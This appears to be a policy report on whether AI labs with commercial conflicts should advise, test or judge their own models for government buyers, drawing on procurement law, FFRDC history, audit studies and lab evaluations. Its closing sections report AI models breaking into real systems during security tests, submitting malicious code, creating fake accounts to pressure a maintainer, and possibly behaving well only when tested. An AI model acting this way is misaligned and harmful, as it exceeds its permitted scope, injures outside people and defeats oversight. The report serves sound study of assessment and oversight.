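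An outsider who can check the lab's test plan, as the fourth condition requires, could not necessarily have written it, because checking is often easier than thinking of the problem in the first place. The finding of need may therefore still hold. A tester who had never considered camouflage netting could quickly see, once someone mentioned it, that 5 percent of scenes was too few. Section 207 already requires independent advice on systems engineering for major programs, so the Army should have someone who could make that check.

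An official could therefore defend the exception for a narrow job that outsiders can check, but probably could not honestly make the second finding for a lab that wrote the test, ran it and reported whether its own model passed.

### Describing the model, designing the test and judging the result

A lab that advises on the drone might describe how its own model works and fails, design the test, or judge the result, and these jobs need different rules. The government most needs the lab to describe the model and has the least reason to trust it to judge the result. Federal purchasing rules already make a similar distinction, although they were not written with AI in mind.

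Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Preparing specifications or work statements*, a company that gives the government data about its own product at the government's request can still sell the product, even if the government paid for the data. By the same logic, a lab could give the Army its model's miss rates, list the conditions it had trained the model on too little, and explain how an upgrade might change the results. The Army could check many of these statements by running the model, and could write penalties for false ones into the contract. It would have more trouble detecting a failure that the lab left out.

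The same section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation lets companies help with specifications as representatives of their industry if government officials supervise and control the work. A company that helped prepare a work statement can also compete for the contract if other contractors helped prepare it too. The drafters relied on officials or other companies to counter any bias.

The DFARS definition of SETA likewise excludes a developer's own design work and supervised help with work statements. But the exclusion for supervised help does not include test requirements, which are on the list of SETA tasks. A lab that drafted the drone tests under an advisory contract would therefore trigger the section 207 bar even if an Army official supervised every meeting.

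The Army could follow the same logic without hiring a lab as its adviser. It could ask several labs which conditions cause models to fail, publish their answers, and have its own staff or an independent adviser write the test. In the invented example, the labs would suggest smoke and netting, and the Army would decide how many scenes of each to include and how many misses to allow.

The Commerce Department or another agency could use a similar process for tests that decide whether a lab may release a model. Paying one lab to write such tests would be riskier. Under the 2025 proposal, a contractor has a conflict of interest if it helps an agency write policies that may later govern the contractor. Congress ordered the rule after an outcry over a consultancy that advised drug companies and their federal regulator at the same time, according to Prince and colleagues.

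The rules are much less lenient about judging test results. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Providing evaluation services*, an agency can't hire a company to evaluate its own offers, or a competitor's, without safeguards for objectivity. The SETA list also includes evaluating test data, with no exclusion for developers. A lab could still explain a surprising result, for example by showing the testers that they had set up the drone's camera incorrectly. Someone else should decide whether to repeat the test and whether the model passed.

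The acceptable-risk option in the 2025 proposal fits poorly with this distinction, because it covers impaired objectivity but not unfair competitive advantage. An officer therefore couldn't accept the risk of a lab writing the rules for a competition it planned to enter, but might accept the risk of the lab reviewing its own product. The drafters treated the two differently because biased rules are unfair to other bidders, while a biased review mainly harms the government, which can choose to take that risk. But if the product is a weapon, a biased review also puts soldiers at risk.

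Officials could put the three tasks in separate contracts, much as the guidance accompanying the DFARS recommends for SETA and development work. The lab, as a supplier, would describe its model, several companies would contribute to the test, and a firm with nothing to sell would judge the result.

### Having labs assess each other

Finding such a firm may be difficult, and rival labs are an obvious alternative. They have skilled testers, plenty of computing power, and no reason to hide a competitor's failures. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025.

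The rule on evaluation covers competitors' offers because rivals have a conflict too. If two labs want the drone subcontract, each gains when the other's model fails. A rival designing the test might fill it with netting scenes, and one judging the results might treat minor errors as serious.

But officials can check a rival's exaggerations more easily than a developer's omissions. If a rival reports that the model missed a truck, the Army can run the same video to check, but it would not know which video to run if the developer kept quiet about the miss. So a rival could help find failures, as long as it did not decide how many were acceptable.

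Rival labs that regularly test each other could also learn to go easy, each expecting the same in return. All the labs would benefit if the Army overlooked a weakness that their models shared. They would also benefit if it bought AI drones when ordinary ones would have worked better, so a rival lab would be a poor source of advice on whether to buy AI at all.

Assessors would also see competitors' secrets. To find the netting problem quickly, a rival might want the developer's training records, which could reveal how the developer had built a better model. Confidentiality agreements and a firewall are well suited to this problem. The tests could run on government computers, and the rival's testers could stay off competing projects for a year or two, though they would still remember what they had learned. If the developer withheld its records, the rival would lose some of its advantage over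 an ordinary outside tester.

Cooperation among labs also carries a legal risk. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

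Most antitrust experts questioned for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The suit concerns public statements about the pace of development, so it does not directly test whether labs may assess each other's models. But an agreement among labs on which models were good enough to sell could look like competitors deciding who may enter the market. The risk would probably be lower if the government chose the tests and each lab reported its findings only to the government.

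## The case for a permanent independent adviser

If a lab may describe its own model but not judge it, someone else has to design the test and interpret the results. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) could do this, and the DFARS lists FFRDCs first among the independent sources of advice on major weapon programs. An FFRDC is supposed to have no interest in a sale, unlike a firm that uses a mitigation plan to try to control its interest.

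### How an FFRDC works

The Pentagon's FFRDCs include Lincoln Laboratory at MIT and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The rules for these centers used to be in section 35.017 of the FAR, but the FAR overhaul rewrote them as subpart 35.4. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* requires contracting officers to use the new text from February 1, 2026.

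Under *FAR Overhaul*, a center gets special access to government staff and facilities, and to sensitive data, including suppliers' trade secrets. In return, it must work in the public interest, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to its sponsor. It can't use its access to compete with private firms, and it can't manufacture in quantity unless Congress authorizes it.

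A written sponsoring agreement sets out the center's purpose, whether it may work for anyone else, and what happens to its assets and reserves if the relationship ends. The agreement must also bar the center from competing for federal contracts, except the contract to run an FFRDC. The agreement lasts up to five years. Before renewing it, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center, whether someone else could do the work, and whether the center has stayed objective, up to date and cost-effective. The head of the sponsoring agency makes the final decision on renewal.

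A university, a nonprofit or an industrial firm can run an FFRDC as a separate unit, and the ban on competing does not cover the parent's other business. In theory a frontier lab could host one, if the sponsor accepted that the unit was free of conflicts. That would revive the separate affiliate that defense companies proposed in 2010, with the same doubts about its objectivity. As an extra safeguard, the Pentagon can't fund a center whose director also sits on the board of a for-profit Pentagon contractor, unless it has approved the center's conflict policy.

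Congress has long used annual defense spending acts to cap the staff-years of technical work that the Pentagon may fund at its federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). When the cap is tight, more work on AI leaves fewer staff-years for satellites or missile defense.

Starting a new center takes time. The sponsor must confirm that existing sources can't meet the need, give at least 90 days' public notice, and make sure the government has enough expertise to evaluate the center's work. The Pentagon must also report to Congress and wait 60 days before spending money on a new center. The expertise requirement is awkward for AI, since an agency that wants an adviser because it has no experts would still need a few to evaluate the adviser's work.

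### Ramo-Wooldridge and the Atlas missile

The Air Force faced a similar shortage of expertise in 1954, when it wanted a missile that could reach the Soviet Union. The aircraft maker Convair had been working on one, the Atlas, since 1946. In February 1954, a panel of scientists led by the mathematician John von Neumann called for a radical reorganization. The panel wanted a new group of unusually able scientists and engineers to direct the whole program, including Convair's part, and thought the government might have to draft them from universities and industry. The Air Force Management Study Committee (1960), which reviewed the arrangement, reprinted the panel's advice.

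In 1954 the Air Force turned to Ramo-Wooldridge, which the engineers Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge had founded the year before after leaving Hughes Aircraft. An Air Force study that August recommended putting the company in charge of systems engineering and technical direction, but barring it from developing or producing the missile or any of its components. The study argued that a company with no missile to sell could be objective. It might also attract scientists who would not work for an aircraft maker. The Air Force approved the plan on September 8.

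Ramo-Wooldridge had no factory, but its engineers soon found that a blunt nose cone would weigh about 3,500 pounds, half as much as Convair's design. With the lighter nose cone, the missile could shrink from 460,000 pounds to 240,000 and use three engines instead of five.

Convair and other aircraft companies campaigned against the newcomer anyway. They accused it of delaying a missile that was ready for production engineering and feared it would become a competitor. In February 1955 the Air Force tried to reassure them by formally prohibiting Ramo-Wooldridge from producing hardware.

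### Why the hardware ban was not enough

The conflict remained despite the ban, because Thompson Products, which made missile components, had put up most of Ramo-Wooldridge's money. The two companies merged in 1958 to form Thompson Ramo Wooldridge, later called TRW. The missile advisers became a subsidiary, Space Technology Laboratories (STL), so rival contractors had to open their work to a company whose parent could bid against them. STL also built spacecraft itself, including the Pioneer 5 probe.

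The House Committee on Government Operations examined the arrangement in 1959. It acknowledged that the early missile program had succeeded, but its military subcommittee noted that Thompson Products "was clearly interested in Ramo-Wooldridge's commercial potential," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’—Who’s Got a Better Way?* (1961). The committee concluded that STL "must be converted into a nonprofit institution" to keep working with the Air Force. As the magazine recounts them, these findings concern the owners' incentives and do not identify a design decision that STL slanted. The senators also based their argument on incentives in 2009.

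That September the Air Force asked a second group, the Air Force Management Study Committee, chaired by Clark Millikan of the California Institute of Technology, to look at the problem. In January 1960 the committee reported that the arrangement had worked "extremely well," although early Atlas missiles failed about half the time. It also found that STL had grown far beyond its original purpose, partly because the Air Force kept giving it other jobs. By then several companies could manage a missile program themselves, but the Air Force still needed outside help to do so.

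The committee recommended that industry take over detailed engineering, starting with the Thor and Atlas missiles. A civilian organization with a "privileged and continuing position" would help the Air Force plan, sketch initial designs, evaluate proposals and monitor progress. This organization would not be allowed to compete for production, experimental systems or new technical approaches.

Two of the committee's members came from Bendix and Hughes Aircraft, which stood to gain work if STL lost it, so the committee's finding that industry was ready warrants some caution. The recommendation for a noncompeting adviser is easier to trust because the House committee had reached much the same view.

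### The Aerospace Corporation

STL's owners wanted to keep making a profit, so the Air Force sponsored a new nonprofit, The Aerospace Corporation, instead of converting the old company. It was founded in California on June 3, 1960. In its first annual report, the corporation described its job as analysis, planning, initial engineering and technical supervision. Private industry would normally do the detailed engineering, and the Secretary of the Air Force would decide on any exceptions.

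The new company needed STL's people. To recruit them, the Millikan committee's background notes suggested considering STL's pay scale, counting employees' years at STL toward their new pensions, and offering executives deferred pay or bonuses. The notes also proposed that the Air Force buy or lease STL's buildings. At least three committee members warned that if engineers were rushed into career decisions, the adviser might lose some of its best people.

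By the end of 1960 the company had bought STL's new research center and hired more than 1,700 people, about a third of them scientists and engineers, according to a history on the jobs site Zippia. That total doesn't separate former STL staff from other recruits, so it can't show how much of STL's knowledge moved to the company.

Aerospace's engineers needed access to what missile builders knew, but the company had no contracts with them, so the Air Force wrote "enabling clauses" into the builders' contracts. These required the builders to attend meetings, answer technical questions and accept technical direction. Jensen describes the system in *The Nonprofit Aerospace Corporation as Third Party Systems Architect-Engineer*, writing as the company's general counsel. Aerospace promised to protect builders' secrets as carefully as its own, but would give them to the government if required. Staff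 in sensitive jobs had to disclose their outside financial interests regularly.

The arrangement has lasted. Aerospace now runs an FFRDC, employs more than 4,500 people and had revenue of $1.29 billion in fiscal 2023. TRW kept building spacecraft until Northrop Grumman bought it in 2002.

The history supports a permanent adviser in one important way, which is that the Air Force replaced a conflicted adviser without shutting down its missile programs. That adviser had once had skills that almost no one else could offer. But the Air Force replaced it only after six years, when those skills had spread through the industry. An official could reasonably conclude that the government should use the labs' advice under conditions for now while it builds a replacement.

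But Ramo-Wooldridge began with a much weaker conflict than a frontier lab has today. It had never sold a missile, while the labs already sell the product they would be advising on. The Air Force also paid for the missiles, so it could require every builder to share data and could offer STL's engineers the same work under a new employer. Frontier labs own their models and have many other customers. A lab that wanted to sell to an agency would probably accept an enabling clause in the contract, but the government would need a voluntary agreement or a new law to get the same access to a model it wasn't buying.

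### Proposals for AI

The most direct AI equivalent comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new FFRDC, run by a university or nonprofit, to evaluate models, develop standards, investigate security risks and advise on export controls. It also proposes a smaller version, with dozens of researchers and support staff, that could start sooner.

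A second proposal would enlarge the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy fellow's memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, calls the larger version CAISI+. CAISI+ would test models for dangerous abilities, warn the president about urgent threats, and have 80 to 150 technical staff. As a government office, it could handle official decisions more easily than a contractor could, but it would need special authority to hire and pay experts.

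| Proposal | Form | Yearly cost | Set-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small AI laboratory | FFRDC | A few tens of millions of dollars | No separate estimate |
| Full AI laboratory | FFRDC | About $130 million, if it matched the Software Engineering Institute | No separate estimate |
| CAISI+ | Government office | $67 million to $155 million | $155 million to $275 million |

CAISI+ would be expensive to set up, partly because of security. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and foreign governments want to steal them. The memo proposes a computing facility that is cut off from outside networks and could withstand attacks by a hostile state. Without one, CAISI+ could not safely hold the weights, and its tests would be much more limited.

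In this plan, the Energy Department's national laboratories would support CAISI+ with classified facilities and extra computing, especially while it was building its own. The memo does not price their help separately. Several of these laboratories are FFRDCs with AI researchers, but testing commercial models would be a different job for them. The Federation of American Scientists notes that places such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley mostly use AI for scientific discovery.

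Four senators from both parties introduced a narrower bill in February 2026, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3952* (2026). According to an unofficial summary, congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would create a center with CAISI's functions by law, set up places to test AI systems, and extend through 2035 a special authority to hire technical experts. Creating the center by law would make it harder to abolish, but the testing standards would be voluntary, so the bill would not oblige labs to give it their models.

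An FFRDC and a larger CAISI could work together. Under the FFRDC proposal, CAISI would supply the government experts who must evaluate the new center's work. The Pentagon might not need a new center for the Army's drones, since the Software Engineering Institute already works on AI for defense. The federation describes a gap at Commerce, which has no FFRDC for evaluating frontier models in general.

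Neither option would be quick. The National Cybersecurity FFRDC, which Commerce also sponsors, took 17 months to go from the first public notice in April 2013 to the contract with its operator. The overhaul cut the required notices from three to one but kept the 90-day minimum, so it probably saves little time. According to the CAISI+ memo, reaching full capacity would take at least 18 months. An agency would need another source of advice in the meantime.

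### Dependence on the sponsor

An adviser with one main customer has a reason to tell that customer what it wants to hear, even if the adviser is independent of the labs. For example, if the Army is eager to buy AI drones, a center that keeps finding fault with them may worry about its next renewal.

A five-year agreement gives a center more security than a contract the Army could drop after one unwelcome report. Several agencies can also share sponsorship, so one unhappy official can't easily end it. The CAISI+ memo adds outside checks, with a GAO review after three years and a National Academies study of the center's technical work. These reviews would help most if the center published its findings, or at least sent them to Congress, because outsiders could then see when an agency had ignored them.

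The proposed AI laboratory would also have a conflict of interest through its sponsor, Commerce, which promotes exports of American AI. The federation wants the laboratory to support that work while also investigating the models' security risks. A finding that a popular American model is unsafe could hurt exports. The staff would own no shares in the company that made the model, but they would know that their sponsor wanted it to sell. Commerce could reduce the conflict by leaving export promotion out of the laboratory's mission.

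Sponsors can also weaken a center by giving it too much to do. In 1961 the Air Force issued a policy warning that its nonprofits must not become "convenient catchalls" for work that private industry could do. The Millikan committee's notes had suggested that a for-profit adviser might be easier to keep small, because the Air Force could control its growth through negotiated fees. With a nonprofit, officials had to control the workload themselves.

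### Cost and pay

FFRDCs usually get their work without competing for it, so the sponsor has no rival bids to judge the price against. The Air Force dealt with this in 1961 by reviewing its nonprofits' salaries, limiting their fees and opening their business affairs to inspection. Current rules require sponsors to control costs and consider alternatives before each renewal. The federation acknowledges past concerns about how openly agencies have done this. An agency can also hold a competition to run the center, but changing operators would be worthwhile only if the new one kept most of the experts.

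A permanent center's cost would be modest compared with what the government may spend on AI. Running a full laboratory for two years at the Software Engineering Institute's budget would cost about $260 million, roughly a third of the combined ceiling on the Pentagon's four 2025 AI awards. The center could pay for itself if better advice stopped even one large purchase of a model that didn't work. But nobody can know in advance how often that would happen, and an inexpensive center could still give poor advice.

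Pay is a more serious obstacle. Most federal employees' pay is capped at a little under $200,000. According to the Federation of American Scientists, new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice that cap (nearly $400,000), and senior researchers receive at least five times the cap (close to $1 million). An FFRDC can pay above the federal scale, but the Software Engineering Institute's $130 million budget comes to about $186,000 for each of its roughly 700 staff, and that has to cover buildings and computers as well as salaries.

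A small center could pay better. Fifty researchers at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year, which might fit within the smaller proposal's budget if Commerce kept computing costs low. That salary would match what the labs offer beginners, though not what they offer their best-known scientists.

The federation answers that some researchers will accept less money for the freedom to publish and choose important problems. Some have already left industry for universities on those terms. But staff at a center that tested unreleased models would have less freedom to publish, because much of what they learned would be secret. The work would have to appeal for other reasons, such as public service or the chance to study several labs' models instead of one.

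Recruits from the labs may also own shares in their old employers. Aerospace's disclosure rules would reveal the conflict, but the center would still have to make the recruits sell their shares or keep them away from those companies' models. Private shares can be hard to sell, and a tester who can't work on the leading models isn't much use.

### Keeping up without training frontier models

An adviser that never trains a large model may struggle to keep up with new kinds of failure, such as the camouflage netting problem in the drone example.

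According to the proposals, testing a model costs far less than training one. The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of building an industry-scale model at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while a testing program might need millions a year for computing. Its CAISI+ memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough to evaluate frontier models. Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1, a large model from 2024. An independent center could also train its own small models to study how gaps in the training data cause particular failures.

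Small models won't reveal every problem that appears in large ones. But the missile program suggests that an adviser can understand a technology well without manufacturing it. Ramo-Wooldridge improved the Atlas design before it had built any missiles. More recently, The Aerospace Corporation helped the government certify SpaceX's Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy rockets and United Launch Alliance's Vulcan, according to the corporation's *The History Of Aerospace*. Rockets change more slowly than AI models, so this is only partly reassuring.

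Both advisers could also follow a design as it developed, question the builder's engineers and study failed tests. An AI center would need to secure similar access. If it received only finished models shortly before release, it would have to guess at much of what the lab had learned during development. With training records, earlier versions and regular meetings with the people who built the model, its staff could keep learning from each new system without having to train one on the same scale.

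## Whether conflicted assessors give biased results

In both 1959 and 2009, critics of advisers with conflicts of interest relied mainly on arguments about incentives. Researchers have since measured how much these incentives change what assessors report. The most convincing study concerns factory pollution in India.

### The Gujarat pollution audits

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. As safeguards, the state regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports can lose its certification.

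Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They studied all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, and randomly moved about half of them to a system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Plants outside the new system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which was usually too little to pay for real measurements.
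3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' readings earned more.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. When the researchers had the colleges re-measure a sample of those plants, they found that 29 percent of the audits had falsely reported readings as within the limit. Auditors in the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to do this, which implies a rate of about 6 percent. They also reported pollution readings 50 to 70 percent higher. The plants they audited then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

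Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firms reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This result also counts against a theory from psychology, which Duflo and colleagues discuss, that auditors deeply involved with a client can't be impartial, because these auditors could be much more accurate when they had a reason to be.

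The experiment is strong evidence that the old safeguards were too weak when the client chose and paid the assessor. It supports having the Army, rather than the lab, hire the drone tester. But it can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They thought the changes depended on one another. For example, random checks would be less effective if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired.

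The results may not apply to labs, for two reasons. First, a second team can check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney a few days later, but whether a drone test has enough smoky scenes is a matter of judgment and can't be checked that way. Second, the Gujarat auditors seem to have known that many of their readings were false, and some probably never took the readings they reported. A lab's engineers might honestly believe in a test that favors their model, and better pay or an occasional check might not change their minds.

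Credit ratings are closer to that kind of judgment. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Companies weren't randomly assigned to agencies, so this is weaker evidence of cause, but it suggests that the problem isn't limited to made-up measurements.

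### Whether disclosure helps

The government-wide conflict rule proposed in 2025 relies heavily on companies to disclose their conflicts. Disclosure would help most if it made advisers more careful, or if the people they advised could correct for the bias.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both ideas in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked students to guess how much money was in jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar briefly and from a distance, while advisers could examine it closely before suggesting a figure. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was high, and the researchers told only some guessers about this.

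Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when their conflict wasn't disclosed to the guessers, and about $24 when it was. Guessers who knew about the conflict were more skeptical of the advice, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. They guessed about $18 on average, compared with $17 for those who didn't know. Disclosure therefore left the advisers better off and the guessers worse off.

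The three researchers suggested that advisers exaggerated partly because they expected guessers to discount their advice, and partly because they felt it was acceptable to mislead a guesser who had been warned. Their paper *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) reported further support for both explanations.

Later experiments by other researchers had mixed results. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that disclosing an adviser's interests neither hurt nor helped. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure worked better when the people receiving the advice could also penalize a biased adviser. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid having one.

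So disclosure sometimes backfires, and whether it does seems to depend on what people can do with the information. The students in the 2005 study had only one adviser and no way to punish that adviser. A contracting officer who learns of a lab's conflict can reject its bid, hire a second adviser or write penalties into the contract. An officer who reads the disclosure but relies on the lab's advice anyway is in much the same position as the students. The experiments were also small, and most participants had little at stake and no professional reputation to protect. The results are a reason to doubt that disclosure is enough on its own, but we can't infer much from them about how large the bias would be in a weapon program.

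### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorized some employees of aircraft makers to decide on its behalf whether parts of their own companies' designs meet safety rules. Boeing's authorized staff reviewed much of the 737 MAX while Boeing paid their salaries.

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had strong reasons to play down the software, including a promise to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator.

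*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes how conflicts of interest affected assessments of the plane. In 2013, Boeing employees proposed telling outsiders that MCAS, software that could automatically push the plane's nose down, was an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training. A Boeing employee authorized to represent the FAA agreed. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and had judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. Safety assessments generally assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds.

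The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of the authorized staff, in which 39 percent of respondents perceived potential undue pressure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, also found signs of undue pressure on some of these staff. It concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it properly. Boeing had made the software more powerful during flight testing without updating all the safety documents.

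This case is closer to a lab's position than the Gujarat audits are, because engineers were judging their own employer's product and the regulator depended on what they told it. It is also direct evidence of harmful omissions. A lab that left camouflage netting out of a drone test would be making a similar omission.

But one failure can't show how often delegation produces biased results. The FAA also used delegation for many other airliners with good safety records. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and they might have deceived an independent assessor too. The House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts, so checks by government staff weren't always enough.

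### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own alignment tests on the other's publicly available models. Alignment is how reliably a model does what its developers and users intend. The companies put the models in simulated situations, with some safeguards turned off, to see whether the models would help with misuse, flatter users, sabotage work or try to avoid being shut down.

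Each lab had a reason to make its rival look bad, but Anthropic's results did not always favor its own models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's half of the exercise, reports that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most of the dimensions tested. Three other OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, did worse than comparable Claude models, especially at refusing to help with misuse. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), some of these OpenAI models gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Neither lab found a model that seemed seriously misaligned.

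OpenAI also reported that Anthropic's Claude models were good at resisting attempts to override their instructions. In a test of factual accuracy, the models refused up to 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI took this as a sign that they recognized their own uncertainty, though the refusals also made them less useful.

The exercise shows that a lab can publish a result that favors a competitor, so rival labs may be a better source of information about failures than their incentives alone would suggest. But the conditions were unusually favorable to honesty. The labs published simultaneously, so each knew the other could retaliate against an unfair report. The models were already on sale, and no contract depended on the results, whereas one would if both labs wanted to supply the Army's drones.

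The results also cannot show whether the labs were too hard or too easy on each other, because no neutral tester ran the same tests on the same models at the time. The better score for o3 is reassuring mainly because Anthropic had a reason not to report it.

### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

A more direct way to look for bias is to compare a lab's assessment of its own model with an outsider's. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments, three of which are shown in the table. The two on automated research concern the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe by speeding up or taking over research and development.

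| Anthropic's assessment | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February 2026 | Catastrophic risk is very low | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
| Misalignment, August 2026 | Risk is low | Agreed as a best guess, but for different reasons |
| Automated research, August 2026 | Catastrophic risk is low | Agreed, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold |

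In its review of the February report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey about what its model could do, and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. The miscount may well have been an honest mistake, but a buyer who received only Anthropic's report would have had much weaker grounds for confidence than the report implied.

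Anthropic's August report, *Risk Report* (2026), based its conclusion about misalignment on several claims: the models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (roughly, the ability to do harm unnoticed), undiscovered severe misalignment was very unlikely, and Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop a model that tried to cause a catastrophe.

METR's reviewers accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's report mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

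The difference would matter to a government buyer. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, the next upgrade may not be safe. The buyer has more reason to trust the model's replacement if the safety comes from training and monitoring that work. An official choosing a model in July would have received the same answer from Anthropic and METR, but might have planned very differently for the following year depending on whose reasoning they accepted.

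Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public report. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A lab can have good reasons to keep security details private, but an agency that reads only the public report would judge the monitoring too favorably.

METR disagreed more with Anthropic about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected of future models and did not concede that the July models had crossed any threshold.

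Outsiders can't easily decide who was right about July. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

In all three reviews, METR agreed that the risk was low but objected to how Anthropic had supported that conclusion or what it had left out. Mild bias would lead to such objections, but so could honest disagreement. METR may also have been too critical, since reviewers are supposed to find fault. There was no comparison group like the one in Gujarat, so we can't tell from the reviews whether Anthropic's commercial interests caused the differences. The reviews also cover only one company. A lab that publishes less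 about its risks gives outsiders less to disagree with, so it may be more biased without anyone knowing.

### Two investigations of Claude Mythos 5

A July 2026 security incident led to another comparison. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

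Anthropic and AISI investigated separately and published on the same day in October. In AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often decided that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. When AISI recreated the test, the model frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would hurt real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though Mythos 5 did so most prominently.

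XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. Their explanations for why newer models behaved better differed. The models could have been trained better, or they could have recognized that they were being tested. A buyer would need to know which, because a model that behaves well only during tests could still be dangerous in use.

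Anthropic confirmed an embarrassing finding about its own product, which is evidence against the strongest fears about conflicted assessors. But AISI had already made the incident public in August, so Anthropic could not have hidden it. AISI also had a stake in the finding, because the attack happened in a test that it had designed and connected to the internet, and its reputation would suffer less if people blamed the model.

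Anthropic faced less outside pressure when it first described some earlier incidents. On July 30 it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, after a contractor's misconfigured environment had left the models connected to the internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a criticism by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later backed away from that explanation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the letter better.

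On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave a less flattering explanation. It attributed the incidents to a security failure and also to two problems with the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

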